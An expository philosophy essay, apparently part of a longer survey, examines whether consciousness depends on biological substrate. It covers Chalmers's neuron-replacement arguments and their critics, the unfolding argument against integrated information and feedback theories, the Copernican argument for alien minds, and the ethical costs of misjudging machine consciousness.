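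Unlike Joe, Searle's patient knows that he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers argues that such a patient is impossible. The patient's remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the surgery, when they would have supported thoughts such as "nice game". On Searle's view, the chips support no thoughts. So nothing in the patient's head could account for his horror at going blind, unless his thoughts don't depend on what his brain is doing. This is a strong reply to Searle, who believed that every mental event has a cause in the brain. A defender of fading experience would do better to accept that the patient never notices.

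### The switch

The fading argument doesn't show that a duplicate's experiences are like ours. The duplicate might see blue where the original person sees red. Someone with about half their neurons replaced might then see purple, and they would not be wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers addresses this possibility with a second argument.

Suppose surgeons turn the woman into her silicon duplicate in ten equal stages while she looks at a red apple. Let D be the difference between an experience of red and one of blue, and let d₁ to d₁₀ be the amounts by which her experience changes at each stage. These changes have to take her all the way from red to blue, so

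d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀ ≥ D,

and at least one of them must be D ÷ 10 or more. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable changes could not add up to the difference between them. At one stage or another, therefore, replacing a tenth of her brain changes her experience by an amount that people can normally notice.

Suppose that, at the start of that stage, a woman has the next silicon circuit installed beside the neurons it copies, with a switch that connects either the neurons or the circuit to the rest of her brain. Flipping the switch changes the apple's colour in her experience, and flipping it back restores the original colour. But the neurons and the circuit send the same signals, so she keeps describing the apple as red and notices nothing odd. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that someone's experience could change so much without her being able to notice, even when she is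 paying full attention.

Chalmers limits the circuit to about a tenth of the brain because switching half of it might create a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change. The argument leaves some gaps. Two duplicates might differ by less than ten noticeable steps, or in experiences they were not attending to. A brain also could not share a switch with a duplicate that ran much more slowly. Chalmers concedes these possibilities but thinks it would be strange for the world to work that way.

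He also warns that if experience can change unnoticed, it may be doing so in everyone now. The atoms in our neurons constantly change places while the neurons go on doing the same job, and if experience depends on more than that job, we have no guarantee that it stays steady. This is a problem only for a view that ties experience to every physical detail. Someone who ties experience to a type of mechanism, such as ions crossing membranes, can say that the mechanism stays the same while individual atoms come and go.

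Chalmers originally thought the switch argument was stronger than the fading argument. Mogensen (2024) reports in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Chalmers has since changed his mind.

### What the argument would prove

Both arguments assume that exact duplication is possible at the level of neurons, and that rational people who pay attention are not badly wrong about their own experience. If both assumptions are true, we have good reason to think that the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness. This conclusion is close to the premise Searle rejects, that the only thing about neural signalling that matters to consciousness is its pattern. Chalmers tries to justify that premise, which the parity argument had to take from functionalism.

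His conclusion is about the actual laws of nature. He thinks a world with different laws might contain unconscious duplicates, so a dualist can accept the argument. It also doesn't follow that every program that behaves like a person is conscious. The duplicate has a part for every neuron, and those parts affect one another as the neurons did. A program that produced the same conversation by different steps would not appear anywhere in the series of replacements.

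However, the argument does cover some very strange systems. If surgeons replaced each neuron with a tiny person instead of a chip, the result would be like Block's nation of telephone callers. The tiny people could then take over each other's jobs, keeping written records of what state each neuron should be in, until one person did all the work. This would be a Chinese room running a program copied from a brain. Chalmers thinks this system would be conscious too, although the worker would not share its experiences.

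Tononi would probably object when the workers begin to combine their jobs, because every influence would eventually pass through a single worker. His theory allows a small change to end an experience abruptly if it gives an overlapping system a higher φ. Chalmers can reply that the records still depend on one another in the original pattern. They disagree about what preserves an organisation, so someone could accept the argument for chips and reject it for a room full of paper.

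In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on Searle's argument, Cole connects the surgery with the Chinese room in a different way. A man called Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial neuron beside it and link it by radio to the Chinese room, where Searle is at work. Neither Otto nor Searle knows about the other. When neighbouring cells stimulate the artificial neuron, a light comes on in the room. Searle looks up what to do and works some valves and switches, which makes the artificial neuron release transmitter just as Otto's own neuron would have. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more of Otto's neurons. Nobody else notices a difference. Cole asks whether Otto would, and if so, when and why.

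After the first operation, hardly anyone would say that Otto had lost his mind because a man who knows nothing about him was working one neuron. Searle's ignorance of Otto's thoughts is clearly irrelevant at that stage, and it is hard to see why it should become relevant at the ten-billionth. Searle can say that it never does, and that Otto loses consciousness because he is losing the chemistry that produced it. But then he has to rely on his claim about causal powers. Otto's case leaves that claim untouched while making it harder to treat the ignorance of the man in the room as evidence for it. (A real Searle would be far too slow to keep Otto alive, so we have to imagine him working at superhuman speed.)

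### People who are wrong about their own experience

Some people with damage to the visual cortex are blind but insist that they can see, and invent descriptions of the room around them. They seem to be badly wrong about their own experience, a kind of error that Chalmers says is very unlikely in Joe. He replies that these patients are not reasoning normally because their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe is sensible in conversation and draws the conclusions anyone else would. Chalmers needs to claim only that nobody whose mind is working properly could be so mistaken.

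Mogensen reports Block's objection that if Joe's experience really has faded, the processes by which he judges it are failing completely. In an ordinary sense, that is something wrong with him. Chalmers says that Joe's mind is working properly because it has the same organisation as a healthy man's, but the two sides disagree about whether the same organisation is enough for that. Mogensen agrees that the argument needs a firmer basis here, though he expects someone to find one, since Joe's situation is bizarre by anyone's standards.

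Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the switch. Suppose the switch exchanges circuits at the back of the brain, where much visual processing takes place, and the woman judges her experience using areas at the front. If the front gets exactly the same signals whichever circuit is connected, it seems natural that she would not notice a real difference in her experience. Similarly, we would not expect a guard watching a screen to notice that someone had replaced the camera with one that sent identical pictures.

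A functionalist can answer that a person is not connected to her own pain the way a guard is connected to a camera at the other end of a wire. If our judgments about experience were that remote from it, we might all be wrong about whether our own lives are vivid or dull. Those judgments do have limits, since psychologists have found that people often miss large changes in a picture when the screen goes blank briefly between the two versions. But they see the change easily once they are told where to look. The woman with the switch could stare at the apple for an hour, knowing exactly what to look for, and still not notice the change.

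The essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* adds what Schwitzgebel calls Chalmers's audience problem. The argument is for people who doubt that the silicon man at the end of the series is conscious, although he says he is. If they distrust him, they have no obvious reason to trust a half-silicon man who says the same thing. Chalmers, however, relies on more than the half-silicon man's word. He appeals to a general principle that rational conscious beings are more or less right about their experience, and he says it holds in every case we are familiar with. But all of those cases are creatures whose brains are made entirely of neurons. Biological naturalists can accept the principle for such creatures and say that it fails for people whose brains have been partly replaced. This is consistent, but it makes their view less simple, because they then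 need to explain why cognition and experience separate in those people.

### Borderline cases

Another objection to Chalmers's argument is that small changes can add up. Removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps removing grains will eventually have only one left, which is not a heap. Likewise, even if no single replacement ended a patient's consciousness, the patient might be unconscious by the end. Chalmers replies that he never assumes that each step leaves consciousness intact. He accepts that consciousness might fade gradually, and objects to what fading would mean for Joe.

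Mogensen thinks vagueness still helps the critic. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across much of the brain that has to occur in neural tissue, as water has to be H₂O. As surgeons replace a woman's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is brain activity. Suppose there are 40 acceptable rules for what counts as brain activity, from one requiring at least 31 per cent of the active parts to be neurons to one requiring at least 70 per cent. With 80 per cent of her neurons left, the activity meets all the rules, and she definitely has her original experience. With 60 per cent left it meets 30 rules, and with 50 per cent left it meets 20. With 20 per cent left it meets none, and she definitely has no experience.

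On this account, it is indeterminate in the middle of the series whether the woman has her original vivid experience, and she definitely has no other. She therefore never definitely has a faint experience that she mistakes for a vivid one. No single replacement takes her from definitely conscious to definitely unconscious. Chalmers's two options, abrupt loss and fading, omit this possibility.

The account has awkward results. Under each of the 40 rules, replacing one particular neuron ends the experience. On the most common theory of this kind, it is therefore true that replacing some neuron ends the experience, but not true of any particular neuron that replacing it does. Many philosophers, including both Searle and Chalmers, also think that consciousness has no borderline cases. Whether someone counts as tall may depend on where we draw the line, but it is hard to believe that whether a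 woman has a splitting headache does too.

Mogensen considers the assumption about brain-wide patterns the weakest part of his reply. If the experience of colour depended on one small area, surgeons could replace that area first. The woman would then definitely hear the crowd and definitely see no colours, but she would still report seeing them. She would be wrong about her experience in much the way Joe is. Some neuroscientists think experience does depend on local activity of this kind. So Mogensen has a consistent way to resist the argument, but it depends on an open question about the brain and a disputed view of vagueness.

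### Whether an exact duplicate is possible

Replacing the neurons in a human brain one by one with chips may be impossible even in principle. Seth suggests that brains do not separate their signalling from the work of keeping cells alive, so a chip that did only the signalling would not do everything the neuron did.

Parra (2025) once relied on the replacement argument, but in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* he now thinks it depends on an oversimplified picture of the neuron. Real neurons compute in their branches and affect their neighbours through electric fields. Parra emphasises speed, because a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian is not equivalent to one that takes milliseconds, even if both get the right answer. He thinks these fields let the brain process some information almost instantly, and that a program would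 need longer than the age of the universe to simulate certain simple systems in full detail.

*Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* considers the chemistry that a chip would have to reproduce to replace a neuron. How a neuron responds may depend on exactly where each molecule of transmitter arrives, so the chip would need detectors for every type of transmitter all over its surface. It would have to calculate the molecules' effects quickly enough, while fitting in the space the neuron occupied. It would also have to make new transmitter, presumably by recycling the old. It might be that only a neuron could meet all these demands.

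The reply to these objections is that a replacement chip has to preserve everything a neuron does that affects other neurons, but not processes that make no difference outside the cell. If a cell's electric field affects when its neighbours fire, the chip has to produce a similar field, perhaps with a small electrode. But real neurons don't respond identically each time, so the chip only has to stay within their normal range. It can do that without simulating every atom, and Parra's estimate about the age of the universe applies only if every atom matters. If some spikes protect a neuron from damaging chemicals, as Seth suggests, the chip has to fire at the same times but doesn't need the protection.

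Anyone who thinks those internal processes matter to consciousness will say the chip leaves out something essential. Mitchell Porter once worked for Hameroff, an anaesthetist with a quantum theory of consciousness. In a comment on Parra's post, Porter argued that the extra complexity only means a simulation must be more detailed, and does not refute computational theories of mind. Parra answered that if consciousness is a physical substance, any copy that leaves out the finer levels will not be that substance. He thinks it may consist of the fundamental fields of physics. If he is right, no chip could replace a neuron without loss, but the complexity of neurons does not show that consciousness is such a substance.

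Derek Shiller raised a further difficulty in the same discussion. People's beliefs about their consciousness are events on the scale of whole networks of neurons, so if consciousness consisted of quantum effects with no particular influence at that scale, people would believe they were conscious whether or not they were. Parra expects physicists to find a mechanism that connects the two scales, though he doubts it will be obvious. Shiller's point applies to any process that has no effect outside its cell. Such a process can't influence what anyone thinks or says about their experience, so if experience depends on it, any of us might be like Joe. If the process does have effects outside the cell, a good replacement has to copy them.

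Chalmers's claim may be true even if exact duplication in silicon is impossible. He says only that functional duplicates have the same experiences, and if silicon can't do a neuron's job, there are no silicon duplicates. But the claim would then be much less interesting because, as Mogensen notes, it would be compatible with a world in which only things made of neurons and similar cells could be conscious. The argument would still imply that neurons matter because of what they do, but it would give no reason to expect consciousness in a computer.

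### Implants

Surgeons already replace parts of the nervous system. A cochlear implant picks up sound with a microphone, divides it into frequency bands, and stimulates the auditory nerve with about 12 to 22 electrodes. It takes over from thousands of hair cells, which normally turn vibrations into nerve signals. More than a million people have received one, and many can follow a conversation, even by telephone. Recipients say they hear, and there is no serious reason to doubt them.

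Cochlear implants show that the brain can produce experiences of sound when something other than living cells supplies the signals. A biological naturalist can accept this, because the implant replaces hair cells, which feed signals to the brain, and hardly anyone thinks that the experience of hearing occurs in those cells. Searle could say that the experience still depends on the causal powers of neurons further in.

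In 1968 Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed 80 electrodes on the surface of a blind woman's visual cortex, and she saw small points of light when they passed current through some of them. In 2021 Eduardo Fernández and colleagues reported that another blind woman, with 96 electrodes inside her visual cortex, could recognise some letters. But these devices stimulate the cortex without replacing any of it. The women saw lights because the current made their own neurons fire, so both sides would expect these results.

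The closest thing to replacing neurons in the middle of the brain is an experimental memory device. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tested it in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The device recorded signals at one stage of processing in the hippocampus, calculated the pattern of activity the next stage should produce, and stimulated that stage with the pattern. The patients' scores on memory tests improved by about 35 per cent. A computer was doing some of the work that neurons do for one another, but the patients still had all their neurons, and the tests measured memory rather than experience.

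Engineers have also copied the electrical behaviour of single cells. In *Artificial Neurons Fire in Life-Like Patterns*, Yeager describes silicon chips that respond to electrical signals much like certain rat neurons, including some involved in breathing. Their designers hope the work will lead to implants that repair damaged neural circuits. To replace most neurons, a chip that exchanges only electrical signals would also need a way to detect and release neurotransmitters.

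Cochlear implants offer some evidence about the link between experience and function. People with an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other can compare the two, and they often say that the implant sounds muffled or artificial. The implant also sends the brain much less detail than a healthy ear does, so the experience changes along with the signals, and people notice, as Chalmers would predict. The crucial test of his view would keep the signals the same and change only the material, and no implant is nearly good enough for that.

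Replacing a small part of a woman's cortex perfectly would not settle the question either. Mogensen would expect no loss, since she would still have nearly all her neurons. A sharper test would be to replace the area on the underside of the brain that people need in order to see colours. Patients who lose this area to a stroke often complain that everything looks grey. If a woman with a perfect silicon copy of it said that colours looked the same as before, Chalmers would take this as support for his view. But someone who thinks her colours had faded would have predicted the same words, because the copy sends the same signals to the parts of her brain that control speech.

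## Whether any evidence could show that the substrate matters

The woman with the silicon colour area would give the same answers whether or not her colours had faded. Klatzmann and Doerig argue that this problem rules out some forms of biological naturalism, at least as scientific theories, but not others.

### Type A and Type B

Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two types of biological naturalism. Type A holds that a machine could in principle do all the information processing that a brain does but still wouldn't be conscious, because consciousness depends on what the brain is made of. Type B holds that biology matters because it makes possible some processing that no machine could do. Every form of biological naturalism must be one or the other, since its supporters either claim that living things can do special processing or do not. But many authors have not made clear which type they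 mean. Block's suggestion that consciousness depends on the realiser as well as the role could be either.

Scientists find out what people are conscious of by asking them, or by using a measurement they have already checked against what people say. Type A allows that a chip could do the same processing as a crucial part of a patient's brain. A patient with such a chip would give the same answers in every experiment, even if her experience had faded. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that it might have faded, but they object to Type A because nobody could ever gather evidence that it had.

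They also mention the blind woman who recognised letters using electrodes in her visual cortex. They say that on Type A, we could never rule out that she reported seeing things without seeing them. This is a weaker example than the chip, because the electrodes only stimulated her own neurons.

The objection also applies to the other side. If no report could show that the patient with the chip had lost her experience, none could show that she had kept it. Klatzmann and Doerig can reply that we normally believe people about their experience unless we have a reason not to, and that Type A gives only a reason that nobody can check. That is a sensible policy for running experiments, but it doesn't show that chips can do what neurons do.

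Type B is testable, but its supporters must show both that only living things can have the feature they propose and that the feature matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig find that recent proposals tend to support one of these claims and leave the other open. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to how neurons combine inputs in their branches, but nobody has shown that a machine could not combine inputs the same way. Other writers argue that some features of brains would be extremely hard to build into a machine, but they don't show that consciousness depends on them.

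The difference between continuous and digital processes shows how one of the two claims can be true without the other. A computer has to round off a neuron's voltage, and in a chaotic system small errors grow quickly. An error of one millionth that doubles at every step is larger than 1 after 20 steps, since 2²⁰ is about 1,050,000. A digital copy of a chaotic brain would therefore soon behave differently from the original. But the weather is chaotic too, and computers can still reproduce the size and speed of hurricanes and how they form. The copy might similarly depart from the brain's exact path but keep the same general patterns. A biological naturalist would need to show that consciousness depends on the exact path.

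Type B and computational functionalism can both be true, if consciousness requires a certain computation that only living cells can carry out. They could also both be false, if consciousness depends on something that is neither computational nor found only in living things, as integrated information theory claims. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that everyone still has to find out which kinds of information processing matter. But this assumes that some kind does, which a supporter of Type A need not accept. Their argument shows what scientists can usefully investigate, but it doesn't establish what consciousness depends on.

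### The unfolding argument

The case against Type A adapts an argument from a 2019 paper by Doerig, Schurger and colleagues. *The Unfolding Argument* criticises theories that tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, such as integrated information theory and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory. On Lamme's theory, the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and people consciously see something only when later areas signal back to earlier ones. Both theories imply that a feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, is never conscious.

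A feedforward network can nevertheless do the same job as a network with feedback, at least for a limited time. The two lamps described earlier, each of which takes on the state the other was just in, form a tiny network with feedback. Let A₀ and B₀ be their states at the start, and A₂ and B₂ their states after two seconds. Then

A₂ = B₁ = A₀ and B₂ = A₁ = B₀.

After two seconds, the pair is back where it started.

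Six lamps can instead be arranged in three rows of two. An experimenter sets the first row. A second later, each lamp in the second row copies the lamp diagonally opposite it in the first row, and a second after that, the third row copies the second in the same way. If the first row is on-off, the second becomes off-on and the third becomes on-off. Whatever the starting states, the third row shows what the pair would have shown after two seconds. But no lamp affects an earlier row, so there is no feedback. By the measure of integrated information theory, the pair would seem to have a very small amount of consciousness and the six lamps none.

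Matching the pair for a third second would take a fourth row, which is why Tononi and Koch limit the equivalence to computations with a maximum number of steps. The method also assumes that time is divided into steps, an assumption that *Time consciousness* suggests is at the centre of the controversy. Neurons act on one another continuously, so unfolding a brain would require very short steps and would still be an approximation. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* warns that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds might take "supra-astronomical resources". If neurons were as simple as lamps, one copy of each per millisecond would come to about 26 trillion units for 300 milliseconds (300 × 86 billion), which is large but not astronomical. Real neurons are much more complicated, so the true figure would be higher.

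Doerig and colleagues don't need anyone to build such a brain. Their argument has four premises.

1. Scientific evidence about consciousness consists of physical measurements based on what people report.
2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two networks without looking inside them.
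4. Looking inside does not help, because we cannot treat any kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness before we know how the two are connected.

The theory that feedback is necessary for consciousness is therefore false if the feedforward network is conscious, and makes a claim that no experiment can check if it is not. Suppose surgeons replaced the part of a man's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that received and sent the same spikes. He would still say that he enjoyed the sound of rain. A supporter of Lamme's theory who insisted that the man no longer heard the rain could not point to any difference in his answers.

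The same technique works in the other direction. A designer can add to a feedforward network a part with feedback that changes the signals by a reversible rule g, followed by a feedforward part that undoes the change. Since g⁻¹(g(x)) = x, the outputs stay the same, but the designer can make φ as high as they like. Doerig and colleagues point out that the designer could choose the added part so that, according to integrated information theory, the system experiences the smell of ham while it reports seeing a cat.

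Supporters of integrated information theory accept the mathematics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* agrees that an unconscious system could match any behaviour of a conscious one. It also describes three networks, each with three on-off units, that count to eight and go through the same cycle of states. They differ only in how their units are connected, yet the theory assigns them different structures of experience, and one of them splits into two smaller systems. The theory's supporters take these cases to show that systems with the same function can differ in experience. Doerig and colleagues think the cases show that no experiment could support the theory.

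*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* raises a different difficulty, which is that the networks stop matching when someone interferes with them. Suppose the pair of lamps starts with A on and B off, and A jams in the off position after one second. A second later, both lamps are off. If the corresponding lamp in the second row of the feedforward network jams instead, the third row still has its first lamp on and its second off. But Doerig and colleagues count interference with a brain, such as a pulse from an electrode, as another input. A larger feedforward network could match the pair's response to that input too.

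They do not dismiss the findings that link feedback with consciousness in people. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy, and feedback usually lets it do the same work with fewer neurons. So feedback and φ may be good signs of consciousness in humans because they accompany the information processing that matters. A doctor could use such a measure to check whether a patient was awake even if the theory behind it was wrong.

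### Whether the argument proves too much

Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, because these identify consciousness with a function that networks of either sort can perform. Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, think the problem is much wider. They describe any test of a theory as comparing the experience the theory predicts from measurements of the brain with the experience an experimenter infers from the person's report or behaviour. A mismatch counts against the theory.

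Suppose a theory predicts from a woman's brain activity that she is seeing a cat, and she says she is. Suppose another system works differently inside but gives the same report. If the theory predicts a different experience for that system, the prediction doesn't match the report, and the theory fails. It can avoid such failures only by making the same prediction for every system that gives the same report. Kleiner and Hoel conclude that if predictions and reports are independent, almost any informative theory is already false. If a theory instead defines consciousness by report, its predictions always match the reports, so no experiment could count against it. They apply this argument to both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, and conclude that researchers may need to rethink how they test theories of consciousness.

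Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, turn the unfolding argument directly against functionalists. Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, just as different networks can. An algorithm that starts by adding 7 to its input and then subtracting 7 gives the same result as one that leaves out both steps, and the same is true for every other number. A more serious example is a robot that looks up each of its replies in a gigantic table instead of working them out. If behaviour is the only evidence, nobody could show that consciousness depends on the algorithm, as many functionalists believe it does. That would leave only behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways.

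Doerig and two colleagues had already answered a similar objection by saying that if a global workspace is defined by its function, the table has one too. Usher and colleagues reply that the table and the workspace share only their inputs and outputs, so this answer amounts to behaviourism. Their reply seems right for any functionalist who cares how a system arrives at its answers. A computational functionalist who rejects Type A as untestable can therefore expect to hear that the claim that a robot with the table is not conscious is untestable too.

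Usher and colleagues would rather give up the restriction to behaviour. They argue that we believe other people's reports of their experience only if we have no reason to think they are lying, the process that turns their experience into words is working, and they resemble us in relevant ways, including how their brains work. A feedforward robot fails the last condition. Judging by the cerebellum, the feedforward parts of a human brain also seem to contribute little to consciousness. We therefore have some reason to doubt the robot, even though it says what we would say.

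One proposal is to test theories of consciousness on humans before applying them to anything else. To test whether consciousness requires feedback, researchers could briefly disrupt feedback in one area of the brain with a magnetic pulse, a drug, or light directed at genetically altered cells. The volunteers, who might include the researchers, would then say whether their experience had changed. Researchers can interpret these answers without accepting the theory, so the test isn't circular.

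Similar experiments could support a biological theory of human consciousness, and it would then be reasonable to give that theory some weight in judging a machine, as people already judge other animals by their likeness to us. But the experiments would not settle how far to extend the theory. Disrupting feedback in a person also disrupts whatever function it serves, so a loss of experience would fit Lamme's theory and a functionalist's equally well. Usher and colleagues themselves say that theories should for now be about humans rather than systems very different from us.

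### What Schwitzgebel asks of biological naturalists

Schwitzgebel also divides biological naturalism into two kinds, but his division depends on broad abilities, which are those we could notice from outside or describe in general terms, such as having a long-term memory. On what he calls Flavor One, computers of familiar designs will never have some broad ability that consciousness requires. On Flavor Two, a computer might have all the broad abilities of a person, a dog or a frog and still not be conscious, because it lacks some fine-grained process. He reads Godfrey-Smith as holding the first view and Searle the second, and thinks Block explores both. His division differs from Klatzmann and Doerig's. Someone who thinks consciousness needs a special kind of processing inside neurons that makes no difference to broad abilities holds a Type B, Flavor Two view.

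Supporters of Flavor One have to show that consciousness requires an ability that ordinary computers could not realistically acquire. The abilities that most leading theories mention, such as monitoring one's own mental states or sharing information widely within the system, seem like ones a computer could have. Quantum computers can do some tasks that ordinary computers cannot do efficiently, such as factoring large numbers, but people can't do those efficiently either. If frogs are conscious, supporters also have to say that frogs have an ability no ordinary computer could ever match. Schwitzgebel admits that computers are not yet good at moving around in a complicated world, but he sees no reason in principle why they couldn't become good at it.

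Supporters of Flavor Two have to explain why consciousness should make so little difference to what a system does. Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that both learn, talk about themselves, cooperate with others of their kind and give up small gains for distant goals. He thinks one could be conscious and the other not, but he does not find this the natural conclusion and puts the burden of proof on anyone who draws it.

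A biological naturalist can reply that consciousness may have an important function in animals even if something else performs that function in a machine. In the same way, petrol powers a petrol car even though an electric car can go equally fast without it. This reply answers the objection that consciousness would have no role, but it gives no reason to think that the machine lacks consciousness.

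### Minds with a different chemistry

Pober and Schwitzgebel argue in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* that other planets have probably produced conscious beings with a chemistry unlike ours, which would also count against Flavor Two.

1. Over its whole history, the universe contains at least a thousand behaviourally sophisticated species.
2. These species have substantially different substrates.
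3. Some of the species with different substrates are conscious.

"Behaviourally sophisticated" means capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, at roughly the human level. The number in (1), a thousand species, is deliberately low. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so this is one species for every billion galaxies. In a recent survey, the median scientific estimate was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy.

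For (2), Pober and Schwitzgebel draw on biochemistry. Life on Earth builds proteins from a set of 20 amino acids, but the same elements would allow about 10⁵⁴ different sets, and researchers have found thousands that are as good as ours in certain respects. Life might also use other elements. Chemists have induced bacteria to make bonds between silicon and carbon, and silicon forms a much wider range of compounds in sulphuric acid than most elements do. Life that used sulphuric acid instead of water might therefore use a lot of silicon, although its long molecules would probably still need a carbon backbone.

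The third premise rests on what Pober and Schwitzgebel call the Copernican principle of consciousness. Astronomers assume that the Earth has no special position in the universe unless they find evidence that it does. Pober and Schwitzgebel think we should likewise assume that we are not specially privileged among sophisticated species. If only 2 per cent of these species were conscious, we would be strikingly lucky to be among them. If 20 per cent were, at least 200 species would be conscious, and it would be odd if they all had our chemistry.

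One might object that luck is not involved, because anyone who wonders whether they are conscious will be conscious, however rare consciousness is. Pober and Schwitzgebel can answer that their principle is a default against treating ourselves as special without a reason, and that it would still be arbitrary to choose our own chemistry as the only one that supports consciousness. This seems fair, but the principle would remain a default rather than an observation even if we met the aliens. They might tell us about their pains, but someone who thought that only our amino acids could support pain would still not believe them.

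The argument avoids the difficulties of replacing neurons one by one. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree with Block and Godfrey-Smith that a silicon chip probably could not do everything a neuron does. They think this shows at most that a mind like ours needs a brain like ours, so very different minds might still exist in very different materials.

The argument applies less clearly to computers. Every species in it evolved, has a metabolism and maintains its own body, so Seth and Godfrey-Smith could accept the conclusion and still deny consciousness to anything that is not alive. Pober and Schwitzgebel themselves disagree about computer chips. Pober assumes that a material cannot support consciousness until there is a reason to think it can, and finds no such reason in the argument about aliens. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we accept other chemistries, it is arbitrary to exclude silicon chips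 if they can support sophisticated enough behaviour.

Behaviour may also be worse evidence of consciousness in a machine than in an alien. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel and Pober hold that the default inference from behaviour to consciousness does not apply to systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. Aliens who describe their pains in their own language have not copied the descriptions from us, whereas a machine built to talk as humans do would describe pain whether or not it felt any. This reason to distrust the machine's words would apply equally to a mimic made of living cells.

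### Changing the biology and keeping the processing

Klatzmann and Doerig say that a useful test would compare conscious with unconscious processing, and that a biological theory should predict consciousness when a certain feature is present and no consciousness when it is absent. Psychologists already make such comparisons. In one experiment, which Doerig and colleagues describe, an arrow appeared for 14 milliseconds and a larger arrow followed. When the gap between them was short enough, people did not see the first arrow, but they still responded faster to the second if both pointed the same way. Their brains had processed the first arrow unconsciously, and a theory of consciousness should explain what that processing lacked.

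A biological theory could make predictions of this kind about anaesthetics. Testing Lane's proposal about mitochondria, for example, would require a drug that disturbs their electric fields but leaves the signals between neurons unchanged. Klatzmann and Doerig suggest that someone who thinks chaos matters might predict that a brain is conscious in only some of its chaotic states. To test this, researchers would have to find out which state a person's brain was in each time the person saw something or failed to see it.

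The difficulty is in keeping the signals the same. Anaesthetics do not leave them alone, and Campero and colleagues pass on the suggestion that these drugs presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have taken place. Even a slight effect on a cell matters. The two-input neuron described earlier fires if its second input arrives within about 14 milliseconds of the first. If a drug raised its threshold from 15 to 16 millivolts above rest, the condition would become

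10e^(−t/20) + 10 ≥ 16,

and the cell would fire only if t was no more than about 10 milliseconds. Two spikes 12 milliseconds apart would no longer have any effect on the cells further along. When a patient then loses consciousness, the biological naturalist can blame the change in the cell and the functionalist the change in the signals.

An experiment on mice in 2018 came closer to changing a single physical property. Na Li and colleagues compared forms of the anaesthetic gas xenon that are almost identical chemically but differ in whether their nuclei have a quantum property called spin. The mice needed noticeably more of the forms with spin before they stopped turning themselves the right way up. Some people see this as support for quantum theories of consciousness. But nobody showed that neurons were signalling normally in the mice that stopped turning over, and they presumably were not,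 since neurons control that movement. If the result holds up, it suggests that spin affects how xenon acts, but leaves open whether xenon acts on consciousness directly or through the signals.

It can also be hard to tell whether an anaesthetic has removed consciousness. Doctors sometimes tie a cuff round a patient's forearm before giving a drug that paralyses the muscles, so that the hand can still move. Some patients who seem unconscious squeeze the doctor's fingers when asked, and remember nothing afterwards. They may have been conscious and forgotten it, or they may have responded without being conscious.

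Suppose a better drug avoided these problems by changing the proposed biological feature while leaving every signal exactly as it was. The patient would stay awake and say she felt fine, and both sides would have predicted this, as with the silicon chips. A researcher who took the drug herself would learn no more, assuming her judgments and memories depend on the signals in her brain. An experiment is therefore less informative about whether the substrate matters when it holds the processing more completely fixed.

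Less perfect experiments could still test particular theories by holding fixed only the processing that each theory says is important. If a drug changed some feature of neurons and stopped people from seeing, but left the wide broadcasting of information intact, the result would count against global workspace theory. It would not count against functionalism in general, because a change in what people report means that some processing has changed, and a functionalist could say that this was the processing that mattered. A biological theory could fail a similar test. If researchers suppressed the feature that the theory says consciousness depends on and volunteers still reported vivid experiences, its supporters would have to abandon that claim or say that the reports were false.

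Many such experiments together could also favour one side without proving it right. If every biological feature that mattered did so through its effect on signalling, and anything else with the same effect worked equally well, the simplest explanation would be that only the signalling matters. If some feature such as an electric field predicted what people experienced better than any description of the signalling did, biological naturalists would have the better explanation. Neither side has evidence like this yet. Klatzmann and Doerig find little empirical support for the claim that any uniquely biological feature is crucial, and think that those who believe in one should make devising tests a priority.

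### Mistakes in each direction

People may have to decide how to treat machines before anyone has run any of these tests. Chandaria and colleagues describe what could go wrong if we took a machine to be conscious when it was not. We might spend money on its welfare, or give it rights that harm people and animals that can suffer. Political rights for AI systems could make it harder to keep them safe, for example if the law forbade intrusive monitoring or tests that involve deceiving them. Some people might form close friendships with machines that only seemed to care about them.

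The opposite mistake could be worse, in their view. We might own, delete, retrain or punish beings that could suffer, and the law would not protect them. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger warns that people could copy such systems and run them at high speed, which would greatly multiply the suffering. If a company ran a million copies of a program and there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program was conscious, the expected number of conscious copies would be 1,000, although either all or none of them would be conscious. Chandaria and colleagues add that it isn't obvious what to count. Chalmers asks whether the conscious subject would be the program, each machine running it, or each conversation.

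Campero and colleagues think the possibility of digital consciousness deserves attention as long as the objections to it leave any doubt. A small chance of a very large harm can be a reason for care, but the same reasoning would apply to the harms of wrongly attributing consciousness, so we cannot use it alone to decide which mistake to risk.

Biological naturalists often present their view as the cautious one, because it guards against seeing minds in machines. Klatzmann and Doerig agree that this worry is legitimate, but point out that the view that life itself brings consciousness could lead people to attribute it too readily to living things such as human embryos. That would raise ethical problems just as difficult as those raised by machines.
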